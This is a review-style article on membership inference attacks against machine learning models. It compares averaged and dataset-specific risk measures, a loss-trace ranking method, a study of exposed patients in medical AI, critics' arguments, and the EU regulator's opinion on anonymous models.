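Krčo and colleagues dropped the theorem in favour of a simpler argument. Fix the score above which the attack answers "member", and let α(D) be its false positive rate on models trained on dataset D. The usual procedure draws a new dataset for every trial, so the rate it measures is an estimate of the mean of α(D) over datasets. The same holds for missed members. A standard inequality limits the remaining random error. With N non-member models, the measured false positive rate is within

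√(log(2/ρ) / 2N)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − ρ. For 500 models and 95% confidence, this comes to about 6 percentage points.

They also measured the risk of one Adult record in 15 random datasets. Its specific AUC ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, while its averaged AUC was 0.62. This shows that a record's risk can depend on the dataset around it, though only for one record.

The averaging argument holds exactly for error rates at a fixed threshold, but only approximately for the AUC, which also compares scores across datasets. Suppose the attack gives the target a score of 0.6 as a member and 0.5 as a non-member in one dataset, and 0.4 and 0.3 in another. The AUC within each dataset is 1. When the evaluator pools the datasets, the AUC is 0.75, because the member score is higher in only three of the four possible pairs, with 0.4 falling below 0.5 in the fourth.

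Some of the gap between the two measures may therefore come from datasets that shift all of an attack's scores up or down. A real attacker has only one model to attack and must choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, the attacker in this example would always answer "member" for the first dataset and "non-member" for the second, and would be right half the time. The specific AUC of 1 applies only to an attacker who knows the right threshold for this dataset. Jebreel and colleagues list thresholds calibrated on the target's data among the reasons earlier studies overstated LiRA's effectiveness.

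### What still varies in the specific measure

Some randomness has to remain in the test, because a single attack on a single model is either right or wrong. Guépin and colleagues wrote that their setup uses "weight initialization as the only source of randomness", which is not quite accurate because Synthpop and BayNet are not neural networks and have no initial weights. For them, the seed controls random choices in fitting the generator and in producing the artificial records.

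The record that replaces the target also changes from trial to trial. Guépin and colleagues took the check of Theorem 1 as evidence that this has only a minor effect, but the check cannot separate the replacement's effect from the seed's. The replacement's effect is probably small, since it is one record in a thousand or more. Replacing the target also makes the experiments in the 2025 version differ from its formal definition, which only removes the target.

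A more basic limitation is that the specific measure is still an average over many models trained on the real dataset, and the hospital releases only one of them. If some training runs happen to memorise a patient's record and others do not, the specific score does not show this, just as the averaged score does not show differences between datasets.

### An attacker who knows the rest of the dataset

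The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has similar data but none of the real training set. Guépin and colleagues also tested a much stronger attacker, who knows every other record in the dataset but not whether the target was included. This attacker can train shadow models on the real dataset with and without the target. The other records no longer vary between shadow models, so the target's effect is easier to detect.

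They ran both attacks on 500 Adult records with Synthpop. The table gives the mean AUC.

| Attacker's knowledge | Averaged measure | Specific measure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar data only | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| The evaluation datasets | 0.636 | 0.792 |

Giving the attacker knowledge of the dataset raises the average record's risk almost to the high-risk threshold under the specific measure. The averaged measure barely changes with this stronger attacker, which Guépin and colleagues took as further evidence against that measure.

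However, the comparison is not entirely fair. In the averaged version, the attacker trained on the same collection of datasets that the evaluator used, but had to build a single attack for all of them. An attacker who knew the dataset behind each model could build a separate attack for each one, and the averaged score should then also rise well above 0.636. The low score therefore reflects both the averaging and how the team set up the test.

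Guépin and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with this much knowledge may be unrealistic. They suggested that future attackers might have some of that knowledge, for example from the released synthetic data or from knowing the people most similar to the target.

### The leave-one-out game

The 2025 version presents the specific measure as a new use of an existing test. Auditors who check differentially private algorithms train some models on a dataset without the target record and others on the same dataset with it, then see how well an attacker can tell the two groups apart. Krčo and colleagues call this the leave-one-out game. Auditors normally assume the attacker knows all the other records, but the Krčo team kept the game and gave the attacker only similar data and black-box access. They renamed it the "model-seeded game" and called the usual procedure the "traditional game".

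The 2024 paper stated that all earlier methods known to the group measured record-level risk by sampling datasets. The 2025 version narrows the claim to say that nobody had used the leave-one-out game with weaker attackers or against synthetic data. It describes the game defined by Ye and colleagues as one for a worst-case record and dataset. This understates the earlier work, because their definition covers any fixed record and dataset, and they mention the worst case as a special case. The Imperial group's contribution was to use the game with ordinary attackers and measure how far its results differ from the usual ones.

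The link to differential privacy is a good argument for the specific measure, because differential privacy also limits what a procedure reveals about one record given the rest of a particular dataset. Krčo and colleagues named the quantity they estimate "differential privacy distinguisher risk". They followed Salem and colleagues, whose survey treats distinguishing two datasets that differ in one record as a separate game from ordinary membership inference.

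Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who writes the blog *Ted is writing things*, points out that an attacker's success in such a test gives a lower bound on differential privacy's parameter ε. If an attack detects the target record in 50% of the models trained on it, with a false positive rate of 10%, then e^ε must be at least 5, so ε is at least about 1.61. Averaging the attack's success over datasets also gives a valid lower bound, because an inequality that holds for every dataset holds on average, but the average can hide the datasets that leak most.

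In the other direction, a guarantee of ε limits the AUC under both measures to at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.525, so every record scores close to 0.5 and the choice of measure hardly matters. A record can exceed 0.8 under either measure only if ε is above 1.39, so the dispute concerns models with weak guarantees or none.

The gap between the two measures also shrank in larger datasets when Krčo and colleagues scored 20 Adult records with Synthpop in datasets of 200 to 10,000 records, though it had not disappeared at 10,000. One possible reason is that an unusual record is more likely to remain unusual in every sample when the samples are large, which Guépin and colleagues had suggested to explain the low miss rate for CIFAR-10. But the attack also became weaker in larger datasets. This could also narrow the gap, because the two scores have less room to differ as both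 approach 0.5. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

*The DCR Delusion* uses the model-seeded game from *Lost in the Averages* to attack synthetic data generators it calls classical, such as BayNet, though it describes scoring every record under several setups as computationally infeasible.

### When the averaged measure is the right one

The averaged measure is useful for assessing a training method before the dataset is fixed. For example, a statistics office choosing a generator for a survey it has not yet carried out cannot measure anyone's risk in the real dataset, but it can estimate how exposed a person with an unusual record would be on average. The measure is also useful to a hospital that retrains its model every month on new patients, and to someone deciding whether to contribute data without knowing who else will.

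Averaging also reflects what many attackers know. An attacker who knows nothing about the other records cannot tell whether the attack works well on this dataset, so the averaged error rates describe how often that attacker should expect to be wrong.

The hospital, however, knows its dataset. If an attack on a patient's record has an AUC of 0.90 with that dataset, the patient is no safer because the AUC would have been 0.55 with another. Krčo and colleagues recommend the dataset-specific measure for datasets of any size, and they are right when the decision is whether to release a particular model. When comparing training methods, though, this measure would make the result depend on the evaluator's choice of dataset.

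## 2024–2026: finding exposed records cheaply, and the dispute over what the risk means

Measuring dataset-specific risk takes a lot of computing. A model trained without one patient's record can't be reused to test another patient's, so testing 1,000 patients with 500 models each requires training 500,000 models. LiRA can reuse its shadow models for every record, but it works best with hundreds of them, and each takes as much computing to train as the target model. Few developers could train that many models every time they adjust the target model.

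In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), Joseph Pollock, Igor Shilov, Euodia Dodd and de Montjoye at Imperial proposed a way to find the most exposed records without training any extra models. Shilov presented the method at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, according to the AI Security and Privacy Lab.

### Reading exposure from the training run

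A low loss at the end of training can mean either that a record is easy or that the model has memorised it. LiRA needs shadow models to tell the two apart. Pollock and colleagues reasoned that the training run itself holds similar information. The loss on an easy record drops within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while the loss on a memorised outlier stays high for much longer. For example, the loss on one CIFAR-10 image of an oddly coloured frog stayed fairly high until about epoch 70 of 100.

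The developer saves each record's loss ℓ after every epoch and ranks the records by the interquartile range of those losses:

score = Q₀.₇₅(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_S) − Q₀.₂₅(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_S)

S is the number of epochs, and Q₀.₇₅ and Q₀.₂₅ are the values that cut off the highest and lowest quarters. This score is called LT-IQR, for "loss trace interquartile range". Here are two invented records over eight epochs.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
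|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Record B | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9 |

Both records end with a loss of 0.1, so their final losses don't distinguish them, but the score ranks B as far more exposed. Leaving out the extremes helps because nearly every record starts with a high loss. Their highest losses alone, 2.0 and 2.4, would barely distinguish them.

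Otherwise, the exact formula matters little. Ranking records by their average loss over training, or by how steeply the loss fell, worked about as well in the team's tests.

### How well the ranking works

Pollock and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked it using LiRA with 256 shadow models. LiRA identified 2,435 of these images as members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the researchers counted those as vulnerable. Of the 250 images with the highest LT-IQR scores, 92% were vulnerable.

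A list of 250 images can contain only about 10% of the 2,435 vulnerable ones, however good the ranking. A developer who wants to protect most of them needs a longer list and has to accept more false alarms. The top 2,500 images included 61% of the vulnerable ones, but LiRA had not identified 40% of the images on that list as vulnerable.

| Dataset and network | Training images LiRA caught | Precision in top 1% | Precision in top 10% | Vulnerable images found in top 10% |
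|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5% | 79% | 39% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-2 | 10% | 92% | 60% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40-4 | 9% | 91% | 59% | 69% |
| CINIC-10, WideResNet28-2 | 13% | 94% | 71% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-2 | 24% | 97% | 83% | 34% |

A random list of images would have a precision equal to the share of images LiRA caught. The 97% precision on CIFAR-100 is therefore about four times better than chance, while the 79% for ResNet-20, though lower, is about fifteen times better. Rankings by final loss, confidence or gradient size never exceeded 30% precision in the top 1%.

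RMIA, an attack designed to need few shadow models, slightly outperformed LT-IQR with only two of them, although Pollock and colleagues state the opposite in their introduction. They counted an image as vulnerable if at least one of three attacks caught it. RMIA with two shadow models had a precision of 96% in the top 1% and 80% in the top 5%, compared with 93% and 77% for LT-IQR. RMIA had some advantage because it was one of the three attacks. LT-IQR therefore nearly matches a small attack and saves the developer two training runs.

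The method can also make training slower. The team trained on randomly shifted and flipped images but took the losses from the unaltered ones, which requires an extra pass through the data and made each epoch about 19% longer in their timing test. Saving the losses that training already computes added no measurable time.

### What the ranking predicts

LiRA would probably identify a record near the top of this ranking as part of this particular model's training data. Dataset-specific risk is different because it depends on a comparison with models trained without the record. A loss trace comes from a single run that included the record, so it cannot provide that comparison. Pollock and colleagues did not compare their ranking with dataset-specific scores.

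They checked whether LiRA's results depend on the random seed by training up to ten target models and attacking each. Of the 250 top-ranked images, LiRA detected 96% in at least half of the runs and 77% in every run. The published figures imply that overall it detected only about 1,070 images in every run, less than half the number it detected on one model. Even so, most of the top-ranked images seem to be exposed whichever seed the developer uses.

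Jebreel and colleagues consider unstable results a general problem for studies that judge methods that need less computation by whether they detect the same records as LiRA. They cite earlier work in which an attack was run twice at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and fewer than 40% of the records detected by either run were detected by both.

LT-IQR also ranks records by risk without measuring the level of risk. Pollock and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled threshold, so a developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether 20 or 2,000 records are exposed. They suggest that the average score might indicate a model's overall risk, but their own CIFAR-10 results are evidence against this. LiRA identified the fewest images on the network with the highest average score.

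The tests covered only image classifiers that had fitted more than 99% of their training images. When the team limited each record's influence on training as DP-SGD does, but without adding noise, precision in the top 5% fell to 37% or less, even with a looser definition of vulnerability. The method also does not apply to generators such as Synthpop and BayNet, which do not train in epochs.

### Patients whose risk the average hides

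CIFAR-10 cannot show whether anyone in a real medical dataset is exposed, because it contains no patient data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined this question using seven clinical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. Co-authors Ben Glocker and Daniel Rueckert are professors in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London, but the study did not come from de Montjoye's group.

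For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared the models' confidence on a record when it was in the training data and when it was not. If both sets of rescaled confidence values follow bell curves, the record's AUC is

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each set and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, means of 3 and 1 with variances of 1 give Φ(1.41), or 0.92.

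Many patients had several records, and an attacker needs to recognise only one of them. Knolle and colleagues therefore gave each patient the score of their most exposed record. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates inflates the score somewhat, but not enough to explain scores of 0.95. With 200 models, the score of a record that no attack can detect has a random error of about 0.04, so a patient with 18 such mammograms might score 0.57 instead of 0.5.

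In every dataset, the pooled attack did little better than guessing, while a small group of patients was highly vulnerable. Larger models exposed more people. On a collection of skin photographs, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest network. With a larger network, 1 in 10,000 did, and with a vision transformer, 1 in 1,000. Giving the transformer higher-resolution images raised the share to 1 in 10. That model was also much better at diagnosis than the small networks. However, the team had tuned the training settings only for the smallest network. They also counted each photograph as a separate patient because the collection has no patient identifiers.

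Small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed records. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed mammograms as in the whole dataset, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density.

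Each of the 200 models was trained on a different random half of the patients, so the scores are averages over many training sets and may be too low or too high for a given patient in any one released model.

### The critics' case

Najeeb Jebreel, David Sánchez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, of the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Catalonia, doubt that such results amount to a threat. Their paper *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* examines 13 well-known black-box attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They argue that an attack is a real threat only if it works on a model that is not overfitted and is accurate enough to deploy, its positive answers are reliable, and it takes a practical amount of computation.

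- Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 10 used a model whose training accuracy was within ten percentage points of its test accuracy.
- Of 50, 12 used a model within 5% of the best known accuracy.
- Only 16 of the 61 were shown to be reliable, meaning that at least 95% of positive answers would be correct if one candidate in ten was a member.
- Eight of the 13 attacks were expensive, mostly because they required at least two extra models.

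No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. The reliability condition uses the formula

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where p is the share of candidates who are members, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. On Purchase100, LiRA caught 4.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half of the candidates are members, as most studies assume, 98% of its positive answers are correct. If a tenth are members, this falls to 82%, and if one in a hundred is, to 29%.

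These counts describe how researchers tested the attacks, and a test on a poor model does not show that the attack would fail on a good one. Jebreel and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They found that LiRA identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 with a standard recipe. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced this to 2.7%, and starting from a pre-trained network reduced it to 0.5%. These changes also raised test accuracy, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

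The attack also became less reliable when Jebreel and colleagues set its threshold from shadow models instead of the target's own scores. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% on the better-regularised models, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%.

These are pooled results, and they are compatible with the medical study. Knolle and colleagues also took precautions against overfitting, and their pooled attacks were weak too, but some patients remained exposed. For a patient with an AUC of 0.95, the risk depends on how strongly the attacker already suspects that the patient's record was in the training data. If the two bell curves are equally wide, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% catches this patient 22% of the time. A positive result is then 96% likely to be correct if the attacker's initial suspicion was 10%, and 69% likely if it was 1%. The 69% figure is below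 the critics' standard of 95%, but few patients would consider it harmless.

The critics' other argument applies to any attack, however accurate. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in the training data. If the data cover only part of the population, a matching record may belong to someone else who shares the attributes Alice knows, so Neil can plausibly deny being a member. If the data cover everyone, Neil is obviously a member and Alice learns nothing from the attack. She might still learn his income, but only if all the matching records show similar incomes. The review calls the first part of this argument a "membership paradox", but Domingo-Ferrer is also an author of the review, so it is not independent support.

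This argument is strong when the attacker knows only a few common attributes, but much weaker when the attacker holds the full record, as most membership inference studies assume, because a chest X-ray or a long list of attributes rarely matches two people. De Montjoye had disputed a similar claim about re-identification years earlier. According to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's summary of that work, he and Luc Rocher found that an incomplete dataset does not give people plausible deniability, and that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

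Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the training data has the same disease. This is true even if the data include only some of the people who have it. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle similarly contrasted learning that someone is a UK citizen, which does little harm, with learning that they had a particular cancer treatment, which could raise their insurance premiums.

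Many studies give the attacker too much knowledge, as critics say, but the medical study suggests that attacks can succeed with less. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The objection that attacks require too much computation is also becoming weaker. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using one ready-made reference model, without training any models themselves, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly detected the hospital rather than membership.

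### What a membership test is for

Before these critics published, Pollock and colleagues had argued that membership is the easiest thing for an attacker to infer, so developers can use it as an upper bound on the risk from other attacks, such as extracting records or inferring a hidden attribute. They also conceded that vulnerability to membership inference often does not pose a high risk in practice, because a realistic attacker may not have the full record or membership alone may reveal nothing sensitive.

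The two sides therefore agree that revealing membership is often harmless, but disagree about whether developers should act on a high score. The upper-bound argument does not settle this. If the best possible attacker cannot tell whether a record was in the training data, nobody can extract that record with confidence, but a high score does not show that extraction is possible. Domingo-Ferrer points out that rebuilding a record by testing every candidate is like guessing a cryptographic key, and is infeasible once the record contains about 64 bits of unknown information.

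Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues conclude in their review that developers often do not need differential privacy, which can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and that regulators could relax their rules. Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy or strict access controls for vulnerable medical models, and cite recent work in which strong guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly. In their own tests, a guarantee covering single records was not always enough to protect patients who had contributed several.

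In the European Union, the level of risk can decide whether data protection law applies to a model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Under the opinion, authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be "insignificant", considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

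Pollock and colleagues cite the EDPB's opinion as a reason to measure vulnerability to membership inference. Domingo-Ferrer complains that EU rules implicitly treat releasing a model as comparable to releasing its training data. The EDPB is more moderate and accepts that a model can be anonymous and that developers can support this claim with evidence that the model resists attacks. Its opinion refers to means reasonably likely to be used, so the critics can still raise their objections about cost and attacker knowledge. But the test concerns the individuals in the training data, so a pooled attack score close to guessing would be weak evidence of anonymity if a few patients were still easy to identify.
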